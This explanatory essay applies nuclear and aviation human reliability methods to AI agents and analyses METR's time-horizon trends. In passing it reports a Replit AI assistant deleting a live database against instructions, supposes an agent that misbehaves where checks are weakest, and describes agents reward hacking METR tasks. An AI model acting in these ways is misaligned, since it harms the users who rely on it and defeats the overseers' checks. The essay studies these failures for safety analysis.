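In CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method), the analyst first judges how much control the operator has over the situation, from "scrambled" to "strategic". A newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, IDHEAS-ECA, covers failures of thinking in more detail. *From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025) describes the five mental functions in IDHEAS-ECA, which are detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out actions and coordination between teams. The analyst considers how each could fail and which of 20 factors make failure more likely.

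In the best-known test of these methods, the International HRA Empirical Study, teams of analysts who had not seen the results predicted how 14 crews of licensed operators would handle accidents in a research simulator in Halden, Norway. The teams' error probabilities for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more, and no method was consistently accurate. The study was also too small to test low error probabilities. If the true error rate for an action is 1 in 1,000, there is a 99% chance that none of 14 crews will get it wrong.

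One reason for the disagreement is a lack of data. In 1983, Bell and Swain warned that most of the handbook's figures were extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and that its uncertainty ranges were based on judgement. Levine (2025), in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, still describes a lack of validated models and data. The probabilities are most useful for comparing procedures and finding the weakest steps. An individual figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Over 100 steps, raising the error rate per step from 0.3% to 3% lowers the chance of success from 74% to 5%.

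### What carries over to AI agents

Like a nuclear analyst, an agent's developer could list the steps in a task, find the ones where an error matters, estimate how often the agent gets each one wrong, and ask what would catch the mistake. This would be more informative than a single success rate because it would show which step or check is most worth improving. Analysts have no agreed standard for how finely to divide a task, as Boring notes, and researchers face the same problem when they define a step for an agent.

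Performance shaping factors have obvious counterparts in AI agents too. The experiments on running totals and failed attempts suggest candidates such as the length of the transcript and the number of earlier mistakes in it. The wording of the instructions and the quality of error messages are other candidates. But nobody has compiled a handbook that gives an agent's basic error rate for each kind of step and how much each factor raises it.

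Dependence is a greater problem for agents than for people. If 1% of operators misread a gauge, a second operator will usually read it correctly. But a model's 1% error rate could mean that every copy misreads the same one gauge in a hundred, so a second copy would add no protection. Real agents fall between these extremes, as GPT-5's repeated attempts at METR's tasks showed. A developer who uses one copy of a model to check another should assume considerable dependence until tests show otherwise.

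Agents also choose their own steps. THERP analysts usually start from a written procedure and ask whether people will follow it, and only occasionally consider actions that the procedure doesn't call for. With agents, such actions can be the most damaging errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. An analyst listing the steps of the intended job would not have included the deletion.

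THERP analysts exclude sabotage as well. Bell and Swain assume that all staff act in what they believe to be the plant's best interests. That simplification is reasonable for licensed operators, but safety researchers can't assume the same of an AI agent. An agent with harmful goals might behave well on most steps and badly where checks are weakest. Average error rates would then underestimate the danger, because the failures would be neither random nor independent of the checks.

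Human error rates also stay useful for longer than AI error rates. People today misread gauges for much the same reasons as in 1983, whereas developers replace their models every few months. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) warns that an analysis of an AI system that learns and changes would quickly go out of date. It also points out that existing methods have fixed categories of task and context, with values that were not set with AI in mind.

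However, agents are much easier to test than people. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without an error. A developer can run that many copies of an agent, though no nuclear plant could assemble that many crews. The trials would have to cover many different situations, since repeating one situation reveals little about errors in others. An error table for agents could therefore be based on much better data than the THERP handbook, if someone repeated the work for each new model.

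### Has anyone measured the AI as an operator?

Most research that combines AI with human reliability analysis is not about AI's own errors, and some of it uses AI to help the analyst. Hildebrandt and Arigi asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent two accidents in which a steam generator tube ruptures, and then analyse the operators' tasks with IDHEAS-ECA. The accidents were technically coherent, but two experts in the method found serious faults in the analysis. The model had skipped required steps, mixed in terms from other methods, and drawn conclusions about the most important failures without calculating any probabilities.

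*Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) proposes dividing human reliability analysis into small steps with fixed inputs and outputs. The language model would have to provide evidence for each claim or report that the evidence is missing, and a human would review the result. This might make AI a better assistant for the analysis, but it doesn't measure how often an AI would make mistakes when operating the plant or aircraft itself.

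Language models can also play the operators in a simulation. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) had them re-enact the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The simulated crew at Three Mile Island delayed its decision for 135 minutes, close to the real crew's 138. However, a hidden moderator corrected the models when they behaved in historically implausible ways, such as recovering too early. The close match is therefore weak evidence that language models make mistakes as people do, and it doesn't provide an error rate for an AI running a plant.

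*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who spots 80% of hazards working alongside an AI that spots 70%. If their errors are independent, only 6% of hazards get past both, so a fairly unreliable AI can still make the pair much safer than the person alone. With high dependence in THERP's sense, 13% would get past both. Skogstad and colleagues also warn that people may come to rely on an AI so heavily that they fail to notice its errors or take over when they should.

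In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri examine how the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 responded when a faulty sensor caused an automatic system to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. For one task, high stress and poor attention raised the estimated probability of a wrong control action from 0.00029 to 0.0008. These probabilities are for errors by the crew. Jafarli and Al-Douri leave it to future work to define how AI systems fail and to quantify their errors.

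No published study appears to have carried out a full human reliability analysis with an AI agent as the operator. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It connects the weaknesses of AI agents to known human safety errors and proposes safeguards in the surrounding system as well as in the model. Some of the necessary numbers exist, such as error rates on chains of sums and Dastidar's catch and fix rates for spreadsheets. But they come from different models on different tasks, so they can't be combined into an estimate for any one agent.

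### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues took a different approach. They considered the usual engineering definition of reliability, which is the probability of working without failure for a stated time under stated conditions, and concluded that it doesn't yet fit agents. An agent can meet any number of situations that its designers never listed, and it may reach the right result in an unsafe way. They therefore drew on the standards of aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to define four dimensions of reliability, with twelve metrics in all:

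| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency: does the agent behave the same way each time? | Results, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness: does it cope with changed conditions? | Tool faults, new data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability: does its confidence match its performance? | Calibration, discrimination, a combined score |
| Safety: does it avoid breaking rules and causing harm? | Share of tasks without violations, severity of violations |

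An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it completes than on those it fails. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its confidence which results to check.

The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. They also attempted τ-bench's airline tasks, but only 26 of the 50, because earlier research had found mistakes in the other 24. Each agent tried every task five times under normal conditions. In other runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the data formats or made tools fail at random.

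Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules. Yet they often failed to repeat their successes, and on GAIA they had become no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Many models also did worse when a request was reworded.

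This doesn't mean that per-step error rates have stopped falling. The consistency score is the average across tasks of (2q − 1)², where q is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always fails a task therefore scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If a new model goes from no successes in five attempts to three, its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. Rapid progress on hard tasks can therefore lower consistency for a while, and small models can score well by failing every time. Most models also already coped so well with tool faults and changed formats that those scores had little room to rise.

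The slow improvement still matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. In *New Paper*, a post about the research, the team calls its findings tentative but argues that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before it stops mattering that their failures are unpredictable. It doubts that agents based on language models are on track to reach this. An agent that now succeeds 90% of the time would have to fail 100 to 10,000 times less often, which means halving its failure rate about 7 to 13 times.

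Poor scores on these metrics are a reason not to trust an agent with important work, but they are not good evidence that it can't cause serious harm, because an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

### One catastrophe in a billion hours

Aviation has much stricter targets for the worst failures. Rabanser and colleagues report that the certification target for catastrophic failure is a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators accept higher probabilities for less serious failures.

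Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours in METR's tests. With a constant hazard rate, that would mean about a 6% chance of failing in each hour of human work, more than 50 million times aviation's figure. Closing that gap would take about 26 halvings of the failure rate. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because failing one of METR's software tasks harms nobody, whereas aviation's target covers only failures that could destroy an aircraft. A fair comparison would require knowing how often agents cause catastrophes, which benchmark success rates don't measure.

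Aircraft engineers don't expect people to meet this standard either. A pilot who gets one action in a thousand wrong is doing well by the norms of human reliability analysis. Engineers therefore try to design aircraft so that no single mistake or broken part causes a crash. They can't prove by testing alone that the catastrophe rate is low enough, since showing that it is below one in a billion per flight hour with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. Instead, they calculate the rate from how often parts fail and the ways parts can fail together.

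In principle, developers could do the same with agents. If two independent safeguards each failed once in about 32,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But by THERP's formula, even low dependence between them would make them fail together about 1,600 times as often. To meet the target with two AI models as the safeguards, a developer would have to show that the second model misses no more than about 1 in 32,000 of the dangerous errors that get past the first. Testing this directly would take nearly 100,000 examples of such errors.

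## How fast have agents' task horizons grown?

How soon agents could meet standards like these depends on how fast their failure rates are falling. The best record of this is METR's time-horizon series, which covers models released since 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, reported that the frontier 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

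In January 2026, METR recalculated the trend with its larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). METR gives these doubling times, with 95% intervals where it calculated them:

| Models included | Original tasks (TH1) | TH1.1 | Growth per year on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
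| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

On both sets of tasks, growth looks faster when measured from a later date. The long-run figure did not change, partly because METR reused its original estimates for the oldest models.

The difference between the two middle columns comes mostly from the choice of tasks. New models don't explain it, since the newest one, Claude Opus 4.5, is in both. On the new set of tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also changed its testing software, but this had a relatively small effect.

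Estimates for recent years rest on few frontier models, so they depend heavily on which models and dates the analyst includes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt estimated that horizons doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that rapidly expanding reinforcement learning could produce an eight-hour horizon by that August. Developers expanded it greatly, but horizons grew only somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

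The horizons of some of the main models were as follows:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon on TH1 | 50% horizon on TH1.1 | 95% interval on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 1 h | 0.5–1.8 h |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1.2–3.4 h |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | 2–8 h |
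| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2.8–12 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not tested | 12 h | 5.3–66 h |

According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes on the original tasks, compared with 20 minutes for the previous best models.

Every TH1.1 figure except Opus 4.6's predates 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. Its software had penalized steep curves, so every model's success rate appeared to fall too gradually as tasks got longer. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), this tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so it would have made growth look slightly too fast. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

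### Running out of long tasks

The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than three and a half doublings above the lower end, which is about 16 months of progress at the 131-day pace. METR can say with some confidence that Opus 4.6 was better than the models of early 2025, but it can't say whether the model's horizon was closer to one working day or one working week.

The main reason is that METR had few tasks hard enough to challenge Opus 4.6. None took people longer than 30 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counts 19 software engineering tasks in the set that were estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. When a model fails so few of the longest tasks, the estimate of the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% depends heavily on a handful of results and on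 the shape of the fitted curve.

A few tasks can substantially change a model's measured horizon. When METR left out the 15% of its tasks that are publicly available, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of its advantage on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research problems. It succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Training on the public tasks could explain this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is good at problems that involve making a program or model perform as well as possible.

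The recorded lengths of the longest tasks are also doubtful, because most are estimates. METR compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, and concluded that 80% of estimates are within about a factor of four of the true length. Errors of this size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up among the longest. METR's rough correction for this would lower frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. When METR instead treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, so a few wildly inflated estimates can't explain the long horizons.

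METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that TH1.1 was already nearly saturated, meaning that the best models succeeded at too many of its tasks for the suite to measure differences between them. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. At that time, the page also had no horizons for the frontier models Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

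Cheating adds a different kind of uncertainty. An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it exploits a flaw in a task or its scoring to pass without doing the intended work. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find runs where this happens, and human reviewers then decide how to score them. These runs don't show whether the agent could have done the task honestly, so counting them as failures may understate its ability, and counting them as successes may greatly overstate it.

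METR's time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. That range spans more than four and a half doublings, which is wider than the whole statistical interval for Opus 4.6. Adding longer tasks doesn't solve this problem unless they are also harder to cheat on.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a set of tasks called TH2. Some of these tasks would take people far longer than any in the earlier sets, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse when METR tested them on more open-ended work that requires judgement.

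The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and task horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal cites reporting by The Information and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of the models that had reached this level.

The original trend, from March 2025, was one doubling every seven months. Both news articles describe the update as continuing that trend, but they give the doubling time as four months. That is close to the 131 days that METR calculated in January 2026 for models released since 2023.

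A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or tenfold growth per year. This is much faster than the long-run trend and almost the same as the 109 days METR found on its original tasks for models released since 2024, but slower than the 89 days on TH1.1. The tasks changed each time, so the figures don't show that growth slowed in 2026. The rapid growth since 2024 continued when METR measured it with longer tasks.

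Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how hard it was to tell these trends apart at the time. On 14 January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and extending the 2019 to 2025 trend gave slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and thought there was a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. But METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6, which came out in February, was about 12 hours. One more doubling would reach Cotra's median, with ten months of the year left. By 5 March, Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought the forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

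The new guess amounts to a bet on the fastest of METR's trends. Starting from 12 hours at the end of February, these are the horizons that each doubling time would produce by the end of December:

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 35 hours |
| 131 days | 60 hours |
| 89 days | 128 hours |

If a working week means 40 hours, the November result is at the upper end of Cotra's first forecast and well short of the second. The comparison is approximate because the tasks differ and METR's starting estimate for Opus 4.6 could easily have been too high. Still, Cotra may have overreacted to one noisy measurement when revising the forecast in March.

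Cotra also doubts that time horizons will remain meaningful for projects lasting weeks or months. A one-hour debugging task is hard to split up, but several people can often finish a month-long software project faster by working on different parts, so the hours one person would need may overstate how hard the project is. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring large projects by how long a team would take.

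Agents had already completed some very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Cotra estimated in March that agents' horizons for this kind of work were already above 100 hours. A horizon measured on one type of task can therefore greatly underestimate the horizon on another, even within software.

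### How much depends on the method?

An error that scales every task's recorded length by the same factor changes the horizons but not the doubling time. If METR had recorded every task as twice as long as it was, every model's horizon would be twice as long too, and the line on a logarithmic chart would move up without becoming steeper. An error distorts the growth rate only if it affects short and long tasks differently.

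In November 2026, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* tested this on METR's data. METR treats the time humans need for each task as an exact number, although it may come from one or two people, or from an estimate if nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty in the calculation and tried several other ways of handling the human results. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

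The horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's testers differed in speed from the average expert by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail is probably harder than it appears from successful attempts alone. METR's own correction for overestimated tasks lowers horizons by a similar amount, so there is no clear reason to think that the published horizons are too long or too short overall.

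At a doubling time of 3.6 months, even a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which agents reach a given horizon by only a little over four months. But the effect of a wrong doubling time grows the further ahead one forecasts.

ErnestScribbler identified a possible bias in METR's estimate of the growth rate that only METR has the data to check. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, those people would have finished them faster than the testers who did the easy tasks would have. The recorded lengths of hard tasks would then be too short, as would the estimated horizons of the newest models, and true growth would be faster than METR reports.

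In an October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian examine whether each doubling of the task horizon represents the same amount of progress. METR assumes that doubling a task's length always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data, and used the same curve for all 26 models. To test it, they repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the results on those set aside. Their method scored better than the standard approach on all 12 measures of accuracy.

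The fitted difficulty was roughly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Extending an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The new fit mainly changes the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these now fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

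Nguyen and Fithian still accept the exponential trend. They also estimated each model's ability directly from its results, without converting it into human time. When they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's chart, the estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the horizons from their own improved method did. METR's steady line may therefore measure models' general ability at these tasks better than it measures the task lengths they can handle.

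Nguyen and Fithian also warn that there is no reason to assume difficulty will keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than those METR has tested. If two-day and two-week tasks were about equally hard for AI, a small improvement in ability could make an agent's horizon jump from two days to two weeks. If difficulty instead rose steeply over that range, horizons would stall while ability continued to improve.

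Other benchmarks provide evidence that doesn't depend on METR's tasks. *WeirdML time horizons* uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and finds a doubling time of about five months, which is within the range of METR's estimates. But the task lengths are language models' predictions of how long a typical AI researcher would take without AI assistance, and nobody timed people on these problems. The post's author could compare the predictions with their own estimates for only three tasks.

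The predictions appeared to be much too high, especially for the scores that are hardest to achieve. According to the post, the trend is more reliable than the horizons. That would be right if the predictions were too high by a constant factor. But if the overestimate is larger for harder work, the predictions exaggerate the best models' horizons most and make growth look too fast. WeirdML therefore gives only modest support to METR's trend.

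### From longer horizons to fewer errors

In the simplest compounding model, doubling the horizon means halving the error rate, so if horizons double at a steady pace, error rates halve at the same pace. Cutting errors tenfold, such as from 99% to 99.9% reliability, takes about 3.3 halvings. That would take 21 months at the long-run doubling time of 196 days, 14 months if the doubling time is 131 days, and a year if it is 3.6 months.

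The same conversion works with minutes of human work instead of steps. If the hazard rate were constant, GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes would mean an 18% chance of failing in each minute, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours would mean about a 0.1% chance. Reliability per minute would have risen from 82% to 99.9% in just under three years. Most of that rise would have come by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a reliability of 98.9% by this measure. The twelvefold growth in horizons over the following year would have added only one percentage point.

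However, the hazard rate in METR's data is not constant, which changes the conversion. With the typical Weibull shape of 0.6, the 200-fold growth in time horizon between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 would require only about a 24-fold fall in the hazard rate. If horizons double every 131 days, the hazard rate would halve about every seven months. Horizon growth therefore probably overstates how fast agents are becoming less likely to fail at tasks of a given length.

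Some of the fall in the failure rate may come from agents recovering better from mistakes, not just making fewer. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, with better logical reasoning and tool use also contributing. METR's horizons combine all of these, so their growth measures how fast the rate of fatal, unrepaired errors is falling.

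One proposed explanation for the steady pace is that training data has also grown exponentially. In many experiments, a model's error rate falls as a power of the amount of data or computation used to train it. If the error rate halves each time the relevant data quadruples, and developers quadruple that data every seven months, then the error rate halves every seven months and, in the simple compounding model, horizons double at the same pace. Horizons can therefore grow exponentially because the inputs are multiplied by the same factor in each period, without any special change at a particular horizon.

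This explanation also implies that growth will slow if the inputs grow more slowly. Under the same assumption about data, doubling the task horizon every seven months requires about eleven times as much data each year, while doubling it every 3.6 months requires a hundred times as much. Developers could sustain the faster pace for long only if they started with little data or found ways to learn more from the same data.

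*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 results, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year. It predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computation. Reinforcement learning started from a small base, so until then developers can expand it faster than their total budgets by moving resources from other kinds of training. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also tenfold growth a year, so the November update gives no sign that the slowdown has begun.

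## Will horizons grow faster than exponentially as errors approach zero?

Some forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the one before. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one were 10% shorter than the last, the horizon would become infinite in three years. The compounding formula also makes the horizon grow without limit as the per-step error rate approaches zero, but how fast it grows depends on how the error rate falls over time.

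### Three paths for the error rate

Suppose an agent has an error rate of 1% and therefore a 50% horizon of 69 steps. The table shows its horizon over the next five years, with the error rate in brackets. In the last column, the part of the error rate above 0.2% halves every year.

| Year | Errors halve every year | Errors fall by 0.2 points every year | Errors fall towards a floor of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
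| 0 | 69 (1%) | 69 (1%) | 69 (1%) |
| 1 | 138 (0.5%) | 86 (0.8%) | 115 (0.6%) |
| 2 | 277 (0.25%) | 115 (0.6%) | 173 (0.4%) |
| 3 | 554 (0.125%) | 173 (0.4%) | 231 (0.3%) |
| 4 | 1,109 (0.063%) | 346 (0.2%) | 277 (0.25%) |
| 5 | 2,218 (0.031%) | infinite (0%) | 308 (0.225%) |

If errors fall by a constant fraction, the horizon grows exponentially. If they fall by a constant amount, the horizon becomes infinite on the date they reach zero. If they can't fall below some minimum, the horizon is limited, in this example to 346 steps. After two years, the horizon is shortest in the case where it eventually becomes infinite, so rapid early growth isn't a reliable sign of superexponential growth.

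The error rate is unlikely to fall by the same amount each year until it reaches zero. To get there in five years, the developer would have to remove half of the remaining errors in the fourth year and all of them in the fifth, although rare errors are usually harder to find. The rate is more likely to level off above zero, because some instructions are ambiguous and some tools are faulty, but better checks could lower that floor.

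Each halving of the error rate only doubles the horizon, so horizons grow faster than exponentially only if each halving takes less time than the one before. Being close to zero errors doesn't by itself make the next halving quicker. Even if growth is faster than exponential, the horizon may never become infinite.

### Would an AI as capable as people have an infinite horizon?

The best-known argument for superexponential growth concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do everything people can do. In METR's 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues suggested that an AGI would have an infinite horizon because no task would be too long for it. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so horizons would have to grow faster than any exponential before such an AI could exist.

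Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, made the same argument soon after METR published its results. He asked readers to imagine an AI that does ten-year tasks with almost perfect reliability. He argued that it would be strange if that AI needed four more doublings, taking perhaps two years, before it could do 160-year tasks. He suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the last. With his colleague Eli Lifland, he calculated that this would lead to AGI in 2028.

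The example is less of a problem for exponential growth than it seems. With a constant hazard rate, an agent that completes 99% of ten-year tasks also completes 85% of 160-year tasks, and its 50% horizon is already about 690 years. It doesn't need four more doublings to handle 160-year tasks, because its horizon doubled that many times while it was becoming 99% reliable on ten-year tasks.

That agent's horizon is still finite, because METR measures how often an agent succeeds, regardless of how well people do. Even a small constant risk of a fatal error brings success below 50% on a long enough task. Kokotajlo accepted this in the discussion that followed, saying that horizons become infinite if measured relative to people but could grow smoothly forever on METR's definition.

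Critics also objected that the argument may assume its conclusion. If exponential growth can't produce superintelligence in a finite time, growth might accelerate, or current methods might not produce superintelligence. Someone who already expects AGI soon may conclude that horizon growth must speed up, but can't then use the predicted speed-up as independent evidence that AGI will arrive soon.

METR also bases a task's length on how long it took the people who succeeded, which works badly for very long tasks. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed, so a skilled mathematician could not be expected to prove it in seven years. An AI that completed half of all the tasks that took successful people ten years might be better than any person, in which case a finite horizon of ten years would be enough for AGI.

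METR has similar doubts about what a three-year horizon would mean. Most human projects lasting months involve collaboration, but METR's tasks are all self-contained and none involves repeated exchanges with a human, so it would be unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

A chess example from the same debate shows how a measure can become infinite without any jump in ability. Suppose researchers had rated chess programs by how long a grandmaster needed to think about each move to beat them. This rating would have risen steadily until soon after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, then become infinite because no amount of thinking was enough, even though the programs were still improving gradually.

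*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses METR's data to argue that horizons measured at human reliability are growing hyperbolically, towards infinity on a finite date, while METR's horizons at a fixed success rate are probably growing exponentially. The figure in the title is about 844,000 years. The author warns that METR's trend may understate progress towards human-level work, but doesn't consider the existing human data good enough for an accurate prediction.

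Hamilton's Weibull curves, with a shape parameter k of 0.37 for people and about 0.6 for agents, suggest a more modest acceleration. Suppose the 50% horizon is 12 hours for an agent and 1.5 hours for METR's human testers. On these curves, the agent does better than people on tasks of up to about 340 hours and worse on longer ones. Doubling the agent's 50% horizon makes this crossover point about six times as long. If the 50% horizon grows exponentially and k stays the same, the crossover point grows much faster but still exponentially. The crossover disappears only if the agent's k falls to the human level, and k has not fallen as models have improved. The 340-hour figure is an extrapolation far beyond METR's longest tasks.

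### Do longer tasks need fewer new skills?

Kokotajlo has another argument, based on the skills that longer tasks require, that doesn't depend on horizons becoming infinite. If an agent can do one-hour tasks but not ten-hour ones, it must lack some skill that matters only for the longer tasks. He expects many such skills to separate six-minute tasks from one-hour tasks, few to separate one-day tasks from ten-day tasks, and eventually none. If so, and if AI learns skills at a steady rate, horizons will grow faster than exponentially.

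Suppose extending the horizon from one hour to ten takes 40 new skills, extending it from ten hours to a hundred takes 20, and each further tenfold extension takes half as many as the one before. An AI that learns 20 skills a year makes the first extension in two years, the second in one year and the third in six months. These times add up to four years, after which it can do tasks of any length.

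The argument for faster-than-exponential growth assumes a steady rate of learning. Skills for long projects may take longer to learn because examples are fewer and feedback is slower. If each group of skills is half as large as the last but each skill takes twice as long to learn, the horizon grows only exponentially. Skills can also improve gradually. An agent may be able to plan for an hour, then for two hours, without any single ability unlocking all longer tasks.

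Human careers provide some support for Kokotajlo's view. Employers use week-long work trials to choose people for jobs that last years, which suggests that the same skills are useful at both lengths. But AI agents can already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs, so success at short tasks predicts success at long ones less reliably for AI than for people.

How fast horizons grow also depends on why models fail. A program may take people a long time to write because one part is very hard, or because it has hundreds of easy parts. Greater skill may overcome a single hard part for good, and horizons could then rise quickly, but the compounding formula still applies when there are hundreds of easy parts.

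Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, has described a model in which exponential growth needs no change in per-step reliability. It treats a task as being as hard as its hardest part. A task with more parts is more likely to include a very hard one. If a task has n parts and m represents the agent's ability, the chance of success is

m / (m + n)

The 50% horizon is therefore m parts, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of that, close to the gap Kwa and colleagues measured. The logarithm of m behaves like a chess rating. If agents gain the same number of rating points every year, their horizons grow exponentially.

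### What the measured horizons can tell us

Hilton argued that it was unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. He was also sceptical that people have general "meta-skills" that let them complete projects of any length. A member of the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, largely agreed with him about the measurements. The forecaster replied that the project expected superexponential growth mainly for conceptual reasons, and that existing data did little to distinguish it from exponential growth.

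*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion by fitting four curves to models' abilities over time: a straight line, an accelerating quadratic, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. The data give little reason to prefer any of them, although they lead to very different forecasts.

Such comparisons can mislead when the curves are fitted to different quantities. In one analysis of METR's horizons, a hyperbola that reaches infinity seemed to fit better than an exponential, but the analyst had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms. When a reader fitted both to the horizons, the exponential had the smaller total error, 0.107 compared with 0.141.

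*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons and placed recent models on its nearly straight middle section, where horizons grow by a roughly constant amount per year. The paper acknowledges that a plateau isn't certain. Its method minimises fitting errors measured in hours, so the few models with the longest horizons largely determine the shape of the curve.

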